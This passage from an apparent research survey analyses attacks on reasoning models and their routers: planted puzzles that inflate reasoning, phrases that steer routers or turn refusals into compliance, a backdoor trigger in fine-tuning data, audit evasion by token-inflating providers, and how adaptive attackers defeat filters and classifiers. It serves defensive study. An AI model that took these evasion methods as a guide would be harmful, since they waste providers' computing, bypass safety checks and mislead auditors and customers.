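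| SMTrap | A constraint solver | Average of seven | AutoDoS | 2.7× total tokens |
| ExtendAttack | A program that encodes text | o3 | The same programming problems, unencoded | 2.8× total tokens |
| Chatter Attack | The model's weights | DeepSeek-R1-7B | The same school mathematics problems | 31.5× total tokens |
| Chatter Attack, black-box | Probabilities of chosen words | DeepSeek-R1-7B | The same school mathematics problems | 18.5× total tokens |
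| BadThink | Part of the fine-tuning data | Open models of up to 32 billion parameters | The same tampered model without the trigger | Over 17× reasoning tokens |

Chatter Attack has the largest multiple and SMTrap the smallest, but SMTrap's prompts produced more than five times as many tokens per response as Chatter Attack's. SMTrap's multiple is small because its baseline is another attack. Chatter Attack starts from school problems that DeepSeek-R1-7B normally solves in 424 tokens. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, no attack on those problems could have exceeded 39 times the normal length, and an attack that started from MATH-500 could not have exceeded 13 times the normal length for that dataset.

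The choice of target model matters just as much. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ReasoningBomb's prompts produced 28 times as many tokens on DeepSeek-V4-Pro as on GPT-5.5. The ranking of two attacks can also change. Liu and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb produced 62% more tokens than AutoDoS on average, while Yang and colleagues, using newer models, found that it produced 5% fewer. Both teams were comparing their own attack with others, and they may have put more effort into making theirs work well.

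Dividing response length by prompt length does not solve the problem. ReasoningBomb's shortest prompts generated 287 tokens per input token, compared with 271 for SMTrap's Sudokus, but the Sudokus produced about four times as many tokens per response. SMTrap's zebra puzzles took more tokens to answer than the Sudokus but score only 78 because their clues make the prompts longer.

A provider would learn more by measuring how many tokens each prompt adds on its own model, under its own cap, and comparing that with its ordinary traffic. None of the studies reports these figures for a real service.

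### Whether models can tell when not to reason

The attacks also exploit different weaknesses. A hard Sudoku takes a lot of work to solve by hand, so a trigger that assigns it to the slow mode is responding correctly to its difficulty. The attack hurts the provider because it has agreed to do expensive work for a fixed fee. By contrast, the right response to a problem with a missing premise is short, and long reasoning cannot improve it.

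Wang and colleagues ran baseline tests of how well four models recognize problems that lack a necessary premise. They used intact problems and versions from earlier research with a necessary premise removed by hand. The table shows the average response length with and without the premise.

| Model | SVAMP | School mathematics | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 202 → 2,319 | 343 → 3,093 | 355 → 4,323 |
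| Qwen3-Thinking | 634 → 2,231 | 765 → 1,521 | 3,618 → 7,184 |
| o3 | 239 → 620 | 367 → 1,038 | 416 → 1,177 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 455 → 380 | 530 → 409 | 2,889 → 8,043 |

Three of the models wrote more when a problem had become impossible, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 9 to 12 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote less on the two easier sets, which suggests that it often detected the missing information and stopped, but its responses to competition problems became nearly three times as long. A missing number is obvious in a one-step sum, but in a hard problem a model may have to work for a long time before it can tell whether a premise is missing or it just hasn't found the right method.

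These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a router that estimates difficulty from the text of a request would have trouble with such problems even if its estimates were good, because an impossible competition problem looks as hard as a solvable one. The model would have to detect the gap after it started reasoning, and then stop.

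## What has been observed in deployed systems

There is less public evidence about deployed systems than there is from experiments. Users of a commercial product often can't see which mode it used or how long it reasoned, as a researcher running an open model can, and the company may change what triggers the switch between modes at any time. Most of the public evidence comes from company announcements, one security firm and users' complaints.

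### GPT-5's router at launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 with a router that sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), paying users could select the reasoning model from a menu, or tell ChatGPT in the prompt to think hard. OpenAI therefore advertised that a few words in a prompt could control the switch between models, at least towards more reasoning.

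OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals from real use: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. None of these directly measures whether a request is morally serious. If the fast model writes the bank letter, the son gets what he wanted and has no reason to switch models or complain, and the letter may contain no factual errors. All three signals could then reinforce the router's choice of the fast model. OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighs the signals or whether it filters out manipulation, so this is only a possible weakness.

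GPT-5's router had problems within days of its release, without any attacker. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users complained about losing control over which model answered, and that OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing. The Decoder reported that month that OpenAI also let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

### Adversa AI's claim

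On 19 August 2025 a company that sells AI security services announced that a few words asking for speed could make ChatGPT answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Adversa AI's *PROMISQROUTE* describes three main tests with the same jailbreak, a long prompt meant to get around a model's safety training:

- With the default setting, ChatGPT refused.
- With a short opening that asked for a quick, informal exchange, ChatGPT complied almost at once.
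- With the reasoning model selected by hand, ChatGPT refused after almost a minute.

In another test, filling the prompt with words that meant "fast" also worked. Adversa AI illustrates each test with a screenshot but gives no success rates.

The results are consistent with the opening making the router choose the fast model, but Adversa AI could not see which model had answered. In an earlier test, its prompt had asked for GPT-4o, and Adversa AI acknowledged that a smaller GPT-5 model might have replied instead.

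There are at least two other explanations. One is chance, since a model's answers vary. If the jailbreak worked a third of the time whatever the wording or mode, three tries would produce a refusal, a success and a refusal, in that order, about 15% of the time. The other is that the opening changed the behaviour of whichever model read it. A request for speed can shorten a model's reasoning without any router, as the Think Less attack did on o1-mini.

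A better test would be to send the jailbreak many times in each of the three modes, with and without the opening. If the router was responsible, the opening should make a large difference in automatic mode and little difference when the user has fixed the mode.

Adversa AI inferred that ChatGPT was sending requests to older or smaller models without safety training. OpenAI's documents contradict much of this. The system card lists only GPT-5 models in the system, and describes the smallest, GPT-5 nano, as a model for developers. OpenAI also gave every GPT-5 model its newer safety training, which teaches a model to help as far as it safely can. The fast model may still have been easier to fool, since the same training method can work better on one model than another. OpenAI wrote two weeks later that its reasoning models resisted adversarial prompts better.

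The firm roughly estimated both how ChatGPT divides its traffic and the $1.86 billion a year that OpenAI supposedly saves. It calculated the savings by assuming a billion requests a day and using prices per token, not OpenAI's computing costs.

SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* presents the claim with fewer reservations and adds GPT-3.5 to the list of models that might answer. It quotes Adversa AI's chief executive at length but includes no reply from OpenAI.

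The demonstration is still some evidence that asking for speed can turn a refusal into compliance in a widely used product. In the experiments on open routers, ordinary sentences sometimes sent nearly all queries to the weaker model, which makes the proposed mechanism plausible. But the screenshots don't establish that this rerouting happened in ChatGPT.

### Routing for sensitive conversations

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

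By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it covered "sensitive and emotional topics", decided separately for each message whether to switch models, and switched only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025). The message could go to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations, so this trigger did not necessarily start the slow mode.

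The messages it is meant to detect are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% suggest psychosis or mania. The article also acknowledges that detecting a useful share of such conversations means accepting false alarms.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 1% of all others (these error rates are invented). In a million messages, it would flag 450 of the 500 real cases and about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in 23 would be correct. A filter that blocked messages could hardly work with so many false alarms, but a deliberation trigger can tolerate more of them because each one causes only some unneeded reasoning and perhaps a change of tone that annoys the user.

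OpenAI also reported that an update to the model reduced responses that fell short of its standards for these conversations by 65% to 80%. That figure doesn't measure how many sensitive messages the router catches or how much the switch improves the answers.

Outside evidence is weak. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 of one user's exchanges with ChatGPT, using technical data that names the model behind each response. Mild affection towards a persona the user had named was enough to cause a switch to a model labelled as a safety version. In the most informative comparison, a plain request to shorten the previous reply did not cause a switch, but a similar request that included praise and the persona's name did.

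The two requests came at different points in a conversation, so the earlier messages may explain the difference. A language model also processed and analysed the data. The sample was 48 exchanges from one user, which can't show how the router responds to other people. If Lex is right, the router responds partly to emotional tone. Someone could trigger it without a serious reason, and a person in danger who writes in a flat, businesslike way might not trigger it.

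The trigger OpenAI announced is also based on signs of distress in the person writing. The son who wants control of his mother's account isn't distressed, and she isn't part of the conversation. His letter is morally serious because of what it would do to her, which is a different cue from the one in OpenAI's example.

### How current models set their effort

The table gives the default reasoning effort for some current models, according to Anthropic's *Effort* and the guides from OpenAI and Google. Google's September 2026 guide covers models up to Gemini 3.8, but not Gemini 4.

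| Model | Default effort | Can a developer switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | Only the reasoning before it starts to respond, and not at the two highest levels |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes, except at the two highest levels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | The lowest level is "low" |
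| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | The lowest level is "low" |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal | The lowest level is "minimal" |

Like Claude and Gemini, OpenAI's models adjust how much they reason to suit each request, within the chosen effort level. The effort setting is separate from the prompt, so someone using a shop's chatbot can't change it directly, but the wording of their message may still affect how much the model reasons at that level.

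Claude's effort setting affects tool use as well as reasoning. According to Anthropic, Claude makes fewer calls to tools such as web search at lower levels. A developer who chooses low effort to save money may therefore get a system that looks up fewer facts.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, now use one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, both for instant answers and for harder questions on which the user selects Think. OpenAI has also made the tone of instant and slower answers more alike, with the stated aim of making higher effort feel like the same model taking extra time. This may make the product more pleasant to use, but it also gives users fewer signs of which mode they got.

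### Too little reasoning without an attacker

The clearest documented reduction in reasoning was a business decision. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they requested more reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the change affected hundreds of millions of people.

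*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), an unsigned news summary, reports that in four months the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but lowered the number of daily users because people preferred faster answers. If that account is right, an automatic trigger for slow reasoning can drive away users who don't want to wait.

Without the router, free users no longer had to disguise harmful requests to avoid being sent to the separate reasoning model. GPT-5.2 Instant may still have reasoned a little by itself, as GPT-5.1 Instant could. OpenAI later described the default as automatic again, and its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* calls GPT-5.5 Instant a "single auto-switching system" for all logged-in users.

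A lower default can reduce reasoning in the same way. Earlier Opus models defaulted to high effort, but Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a developer who switches to it without setting the level gets the lower setting. The levels may not be equivalent on the two models, and Anthropic advises developers to test them again. It also warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check in long agent tasks. An operator could easily mistake a skipped check for the result of an attack.

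Other reports are harder to verify. Knowledge Space's *Claude Adaptive Thinking & Effort Control*, an anonymous reference page, attributes a decline in Claude's performance across thousands of real sessions to a lower default introduced in March 2026. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Model selection not being honored*, users complained that GPT-5.2 Thinking sometimes answered instantly. One of them had built a tool for writing Japanese in Roman letters and used the thinking model because the instant one made mistakes. Its thinking time, previously 4 to 16 seconds per request, then fell. Unless the answers also got worse, it is impossible to tell from such complaints whether the trigger was faulty or the model had become more efficient.

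### Harmful work presented as routine tasks

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign whose operators used Claude and presented harmful work as small, routine tasks. The campaign shows that this disguise can work in practice against a commercial model. Kothamasu and colleagues later reproduced the tactic in their tests of split requests.

It does not show that a mode switch failed, because longer reasoning about a single harmless-looking task might have found nothing wrong. To blame the switch, we would need to know that Claude skipped reasoning on some of the tasks and would have refused them if it had reasoned.

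OpenAI has since deployed a partial remedy for requests that look harmless one at a time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on cases chosen for their difficulty, and performance across several conversations improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in those of suicide and self-harm. It isn't clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

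The summaries change what the model reads without changing how long it reasons, and they helped even in a model built for fast answers. For split requests, giving the model the missing context may therefore matter more than starting the slow mode. So far the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions computer security as a possible later use, so the summaries were not designed to catch a campaign like the one Anthropic described.

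### Why an inflation attack would be hard to see

Researchers carried out the inflation attacks on ChatGPT described in earlier sections, including the live test of OverThink, as demonstrations. Malicious use of such attacks might not become public, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that it isn't happening.

Someone with a flat subscription would notice only a slow answer or an allowance that ran out early. A developer who pays by the token can see that the token count has risen but can't read the raw reasoning to find out why. The cause might be a planted puzzle, harder requests, a new model or a changed default. The provider can read the reasoning, but it may not recognize a Sudoku as an attack, and it has little commercial reason to publicize attacks.

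A provider could also report tokens that the model never generated. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three published auditing methods would detect this. The first, CoIn, has a third party check samples of the hidden reasoning for relevance. The second, PALACE, uses the question and answer to predict how long the reasoning should have been. The third is a statistical test for services that show the full reasoning. Even in those services, the token count can be uncertain because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways.

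| Method | How a dishonest provider gets past it | Largest average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Submits the real reasoning several times over | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Plants misleading examples in the data that trains the auditor's model | 247% |
| Statistical test | Adds a lot to some counts and subtracts a little from the others | 51% |

At the highest rate, an honest bill of $100 would become about $1,569. If the auditor rejects exact copies, the provider has to alter each copy slightly, and the inflation falls to 687%. The PALACE figure depends on the auditor accepting training data from the company it is auditing. When the provider only rewrote its answers in a longer style, the predicted length rose by about 30%.

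The result for visible reasoning may also overstate the danger. The provider adds 10,000 tokens to every tenth response and subtracts 41 from each of the others, an average gain of about 963 tokens per response. This gain is 51% of the honest total, so the average response must have about 1,900 tokens. English text has roughly four characters per token, so a typical response would be about 7,600 characters long, but the provider would bill an inflated one as 11,900 tokens. A token of ordinary English text contains at least one character, so a customer could detect many of these false counts by comparing the token and character counts.

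Hoque and colleagues show that such overcharging is possible but do not show that any provider does it. They also exclude cases where a model really does reason for too long, because the customer then pays for computation that took place. An inflation attack is one of these cases. The model did generate the tokens, so even a perfect audit would show that the bill was correct. To discover the attack, someone would have to read the model's reasoning, and with most commercial models only the provider can read it in full.

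## Trials of defences, and how they fare against an attacker who knows them

A provider can screen what reaches the model, limit how long it reasons, change the model itself, or have another system check the exchange. Each of these defences uses extra computing, makes answers worse or leads to refusals of honest requests. Many trials test a defence only against attacks designed without it in mind, and an attacker who knows the defence can do much better.

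### Screening pages for planted puzzles

Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, and two commercial detectors, Lakera and GA Guard, all missed OverThink's puzzles. Kumar and colleagues think that a detector built to look for out-of-place puzzles could catch the generic version of their attack text.

They also tried two ways of cleaning a page before the reasoning model reads it. In filtering, GPT-4o keeps only the parts relevant to the user's question. In paraphrasing, a model rewrites the page, which may break up the puzzle. The table shows results on MuSR, the set of long stories that require deduction.

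| Defence | Planted text | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 544 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,034 | 0% |
| Filtering | Fitted to the page | 454 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Fitted to the page | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed completely against the generic text. The filtered input was 378 tokens long, the planted text is about 350 tokens long, and the answers were entirely about the puzzle, so the filter, GPT-4o, had apparently kept the puzzle and removed the story. The generic texts include the claim that the puzzle is essential to answering the question, which may have misled the filter as well as the reasoning model.

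The fitted text is partly an adaptive attack, because Kumar and colleagues designed it with such filters in mind. It ties the puzzle to facts that the answer depends on, so a filter that removes the puzzle may remove those facts too. Filtering brought the reasoning back to its normal length, which saved the operator money, but it halved the accuracy.

The accuracy figures are very rough. Without a defence, accuracy rose from 60% to 100% when the puzzle was added, which is unlikely to be a real benefit. Kumar and colleagues report no results for either defence on clean pages, so the effect on honest users is unknown, apart from the extra model call each page needs.

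### Detecting text aimed at a router

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and gibberish usually scores high. The team that developed gibberish strings to fool open routers also tested a perplexity filter against them. In one test on school mathematics problems, the filter caught 97% of the altered queries and flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. The researchers then changed their search to prefer strings with about the same perplexity as ordinary queries, and the filter caught none of the altered queries at the same cutoff.

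The adapted strings still worked, though sometimes less well. On the BERT router, they sent the strong model 66% of the exam questions that would otherwise have gone to the weak model, down from 100%. On the matrix factorization router, the equivalent share for mathematics problems fell only from 100% to 98%.

An attacker who uses readable text doesn't need to adapt to get past a perplexity filter. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang and colleagues set the cutoff at the highest perplexity among ordinary queries, to avoid false alarms. The filter stopped many of the gibberish strings, but the readable openings worked as well as before. Having the four routers vote didn't help either. The attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time, because text that fools one router usually fools the others.

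Their own detector, also called RerouteGuard, compares queries with each other. A small language model learns from pairs of queries to tell whether two queries are the same kind (both ordinary or both altered) or different. The detector compares each new query with four ordinary ones and blocks it if at least three comparisons indicate a difference. A version that classified each query by itself flagged more than 85% of ordinary exam and school mathematics questions, probably because it had learned what its training questions looked like instead of what an attack looks like.

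RerouteGuard reduced the success of the known attacks to 0% and takes 0.009 seconds per query. *RerouteGuard* reports the average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On a separate set of 11,421 complex questions, the detector classified 96% correctly, so it would block about 4% of them. These false alarms therefore most hurt users with hard questions, who benefit most from the strong model.

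Zhang and colleagues then let the attacker adapt:

| What the attacker can read | Success without RerouteGuard | Success with RerouteGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the router and the detector | 80–100% | 0% |
| Weights of the router and the detector | 86–99% | 26–32% |

The 0% may be partly due to a weak attack. The search subtracts half of the detector's score from the router's score, and Zhang and colleagues tried only that weighting. The search also scores the string alone, although the detector receives it with a query attached. Zhang's team did not adapt the readable openings, arguing that this attack uses no feedback. But an attacker could write several openings and keep the ones that get through.

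These tests cover attempts to get simple questions sent to the strong model, but not attempts to get hard or harmful ones sent to the weaker model. The detector also relies on finding added text, so it would detect little in a bank letter request that the son has only reworded.

### Checking for prompts built to run long

Liu and colleagues tested whether a provider could detect ReasoningBomb's puzzles, using Qwen3-32B as the target. One check combined a perplexity filter with GPT-4o, which judged whether the prompt seemed intended to cause excessive reasoning. In the other, GPT-4o judged only the first 2,000 tokens of the response, because checking after the full response would be too late to prevent the excessive reasoning. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm.

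| Prompts | Prompt check | Response check | Either check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (honest) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME24 competition problems (honest) | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| AutoDoS | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| OverThink | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| CatAttack | 2.7% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Puzzles written without attack training | 0.9–2.2% | 0.7% | 1.6–2.7% |
| ReasoningBomb, 512-token limit | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

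ReasoningBomb evaded both checks 98.4% of the time. The checks flagged its puzzles hardly more often than ordinary competition problems. The attacker did not need to adapt to the checks, which were not used in training. Puzzles written without the attack training evaded them about as well.

A stricter judge would probably not solve this problem, because a hard puzzle is a legitimate request and the first 2,000 tokens of a very long response look like the start of any difficult solution. The exchange may contain no sign that the attacker intends to waste computing.

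### Caps, alarms and budgets

A cap on output length doesn't have to detect attacks, and it limits even an attacker who knows the cap. But a low cap cuts off honest users' solutions to hard problems, and a cap of 32,768 tokens still lets an attacker use a lot of computing. With that cap, malicious traffic in Liu and colleagues' simulated server took 20.7% of the computing when it made up 1% of all traffic, and 48.3% when it made up 5%, although these shares are probably somewhat too high.

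A provider could also limit the total number of tokens an account uses instead of the number of messages. That would remove the advantage of making each message use more tokens, but an attacker could still open more accounts.

An alarm for unusually short reasoning could catch an attack like Think Less, and one for unusually long reasoning could catch a planted puzzle, but both still seem to be untested proposals. Either alarm needs an estimate of how much reasoning is normal for the request. OverThink's effect on simple reading questions was large enough that it should be easy to notice, but long reasoning is normal for a user's hard Sudoku. And if the alarm relies on the same cues as the trigger, it will treat very little reasoning as normal for the bank letter.

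Kumar and colleagues suggest having a small model, or a set of simple rules, scan the reasoning for signs of manipulation. This could catch a puzzle that does not show up in the answer. They did not test this defence. They also cite evidence that some prompts make a model's reasoning more cryptic, which might help an adaptive attacker hide the model's work on the puzzle.

Another proposed defence is to set the model's reasoning budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside material. Someone who plants a puzzle in a web page can't edit the question, so the puzzle can't raise the budget. The budget has to be a hard limit, though, because a low effort setting did not stop o1 from working on the puzzle. Even then, the puzzle might use up the budget before the model gets to the user's task.

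This method gives no protection against a hostile user, because he writes the question. He can mention a relative in danger in the pancake recipe question to get a large reasoning budget, or word the bank letter so that it gets a small one.

The method can also create a weakness. Suppose a bank employee asks a model whether a customer's letter is complete and correctly addressed. A budget based on the question alone would be small because the question is routine, but everything that calls for careful thought is in the letter. The defence against inflation would then suppress the reasoning even if the son did nothing to cause it. The bank could avoid this by setting a large budget for every letter that gives someone control of an account, whatever the employee asks.

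### Training a model to ignore distractions

Zhang and colleagues at Amazon trained models to ignore planted tasks, using synthetic examples of their own attack. They first fine-tuned the models on example responses, then used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to favour the better one. Accuracy under difficult distractor attacks improved by more than 50 percentage points.

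Zhang and colleagues found that a common way of teaching models to reason, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, can also make them easier to distract. A larger model was not necessarily harder to distract. When the prompt contained a planted competition problem, Qwen3-4B answered 18% of the exam questions correctly and Qwen3-8B only 3%.

An attacker who knows what the training examples look like can try a task that looks different, as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer did when the filter learned his disguise. This kind of training may also make the model less useful to honest users. A student who uploads a worksheet wants the model to do some of the tasks in it, and a model that has learned to ignore tasks inside documents might skip them.

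### Reminders during reasoning

A provider can also intervene while the model reasons, without changing its weights. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, SafeThink, in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*. A separate model scores each new reasoning step for safety. If the score is too low, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the reminder "Wait, think safely" and has the model continue from there.

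The defence was tested on six open models that process images and text, using four published collections of jailbreaks. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 69.1% to 5.7% for R1-Onevision on one collection, and from 63.3% to 5.7% for LlamaV-o1 on another. Intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough, probably because the early steps set the plan that the later ones carry out.

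Reminders that mentioned safety raised the safety score above the threshold, but those that only told the model to think again did not. Without a reminder, even picking the safest of 20 alternative steps did not bring the score above the threshold. These models seem to have needed direction toward safety more than additional reasoning. This fits the finding of Ri and colleagues that a model often settles on complying before it has reasoned much.

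SafeThink lowered accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, only from 65.2% to 65.0%. But such problems rarely look dangerous, so this result doesn't show whether the method makes a model refuse more legitimate requests on sensitive subjects.

The four collections are fixed, and the researchers chose the reminder using 500 examples from them. An attacker who knew about SafeThink could try to make the early steps look harmless, or use Breaking of Thought to remove the reasoning that SafeThink scores. The bank letter might pass without either trick, because a plan for a polite letter contains nothing obviously unsafe.

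The model's own uncertainty could also trigger a reminder, which would remove the need for a separate scoring model. One possible measure is the entropy of the next token, which Ning and colleagues used to start the slow mode. But entropy can be low even when the answer is harmful. If the model treats the bank letter as routine, entropy may stay low throughout, and the reminder would never appear. Attackers can also influence entropy, as Chatter Attack did by keeping it high at each token.

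### A cheap screen that escalates

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that detect attempts to get dangerous information from Claude, such as how to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version.

The first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the internal values that Claude already produces as it processes a conversation. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can run on every exchange. If its score is above a threshold, the system runs a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, on the exchange. The two scores combined then determine whether the system blocks the response.

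Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, recording what it would have done. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. If the probe refused everything it flagged, it would refuse 110 times as many exchanges, most of them presumably honest. Because a false alarm from the probe only leads to one more check, the provider can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch many disguised attacks that a higher threshold would miss.

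The savings come mainly from making the first stage cheap. In an earlier two-stage version, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of exchanges. The cost per exchange, as a fraction of running the second classifier on everything, was therefore about

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43,

with more than three quarters of that spent on the first stage. A nearly free probe that escalates 5.5% reduces the cost to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

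Paid testers looked for ways around four versions of the system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
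| One classifier that reads request and response together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The testers could revise their prompts after each attempt, so in practice they were adaptive attackers. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues describe this system as the most robust of the four, but too few vulnerabilities were found to rank the last three. At the discovery rate for the previous two-stage version, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be chance.

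A clean result from paid testers also doesn't rule out a successful attack by someone more capable. The testers found no attack that worked on all eight questions against the earlier two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A deliberation trigger could use the same design, with a low-compute screen for signs of moral seriousness as the first stage and the slow mode as the second. Based on Ning and colleagues' averages for Qwen3.5-9B, moving 5.5% of fast-mode requests to the slow mode would increase total token use across those fast-mode requests by only about 11%.

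But the slow mode never gets a request that the screen misses, so a suppression attacker only has to beat the screen. Moral seriousness is also much harder to define than the weapons topics in Anthropic's rules. A classifier uses a limited amount of compute per exchange, but the slow mode can run for tens of thousands of tokens. An inflation attacker who learned to set off the screen could trigger these long runs, so the slow mode would need its own cap.

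### Attacking a model's recognition of an attack

Some defences depend on an agent noticing a planted instruction. Bhatti and Vaddina studied published runs in which agents loaded a skill (a set of instructions for a task) that contained a hidden instruction to leak data. Harm occurred in 0.4% of the undefended runs where the agent flagged the content and in 63% of those where it did not. On these figures alone, a defence that acts on the flag looks almost perfect.

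Bhatti and Vaddina's attacker knows which model is answering and has three to six published templates for the hidden instruction for each model. The attacker uses some of the runs to find the template that the model flags least often, and Bhatti and Vaddina measure how often the model flags it in the remaining runs. Choosing the template this way lowered GPT-5.4's recognition rate from 22.6% to 3.0%. The other four models already flagged the instruction so rarely that changing the template made no difference.

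The attacker only chose among existing templates, so someone who wrote new ones for GPT-5.4 might do better. A single AI judge recorded both the flags and the harm, which may exaggerate the link between them. The drop in recognition is more certain, because a fixed word list, applied without the judge, also detected it.

Bhatti and Vaddina then estimated the effect on a system that hands the task to a fallback model whenever the first model raises no flag. Flags were so rare that the fallback handled 94% to 98% of the tasks. The attack reduced the estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points, because one of the fallback models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted nearly all the templates. Without that model, the attack increased the estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. The estimates combine separate recorded runs and assume that the system can check for a flag before the agent acts.

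The same problem would arise if a model switched to slow mode when it flagged a request as suspicious. An attacker could get fewer requests flagged, but the harm would depend on how the system handled the unflagged ones. The flagging rate alone would therefore not be enough to tell whether the system was safe.

Limits on what an agent may do could work even when the agent doesn't notice an attack. The published runs include four such policies: asking the user to confirm, blocking network access, auditing code and reviewing the plan a second time. The judge found no successful attack in 130 runs under each. But only ten of the runs allowed an informative comparison with undefended ones, and no successes in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%.

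There was also no sign that software had blocked an action. The agents may have declined because they had read about the policy, which would again depend on recognition. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend enforcing the limits outside the agent, though they did not test this. A bank could do so by requiring a member of staff to speak to the mother before anyone else gets control of her account, even if a model classifies the letter as harmless.

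According to Bhatti and Vaddina's review of broader adaptive evaluations, attacks that optimize their text for each test case also defeat many detectors of planted instructions, including one built on the same model as the agent it protects. Some newer detectors are designed for adaptive attackers, but one of these still failed when the planted task was of the same type as the user's.
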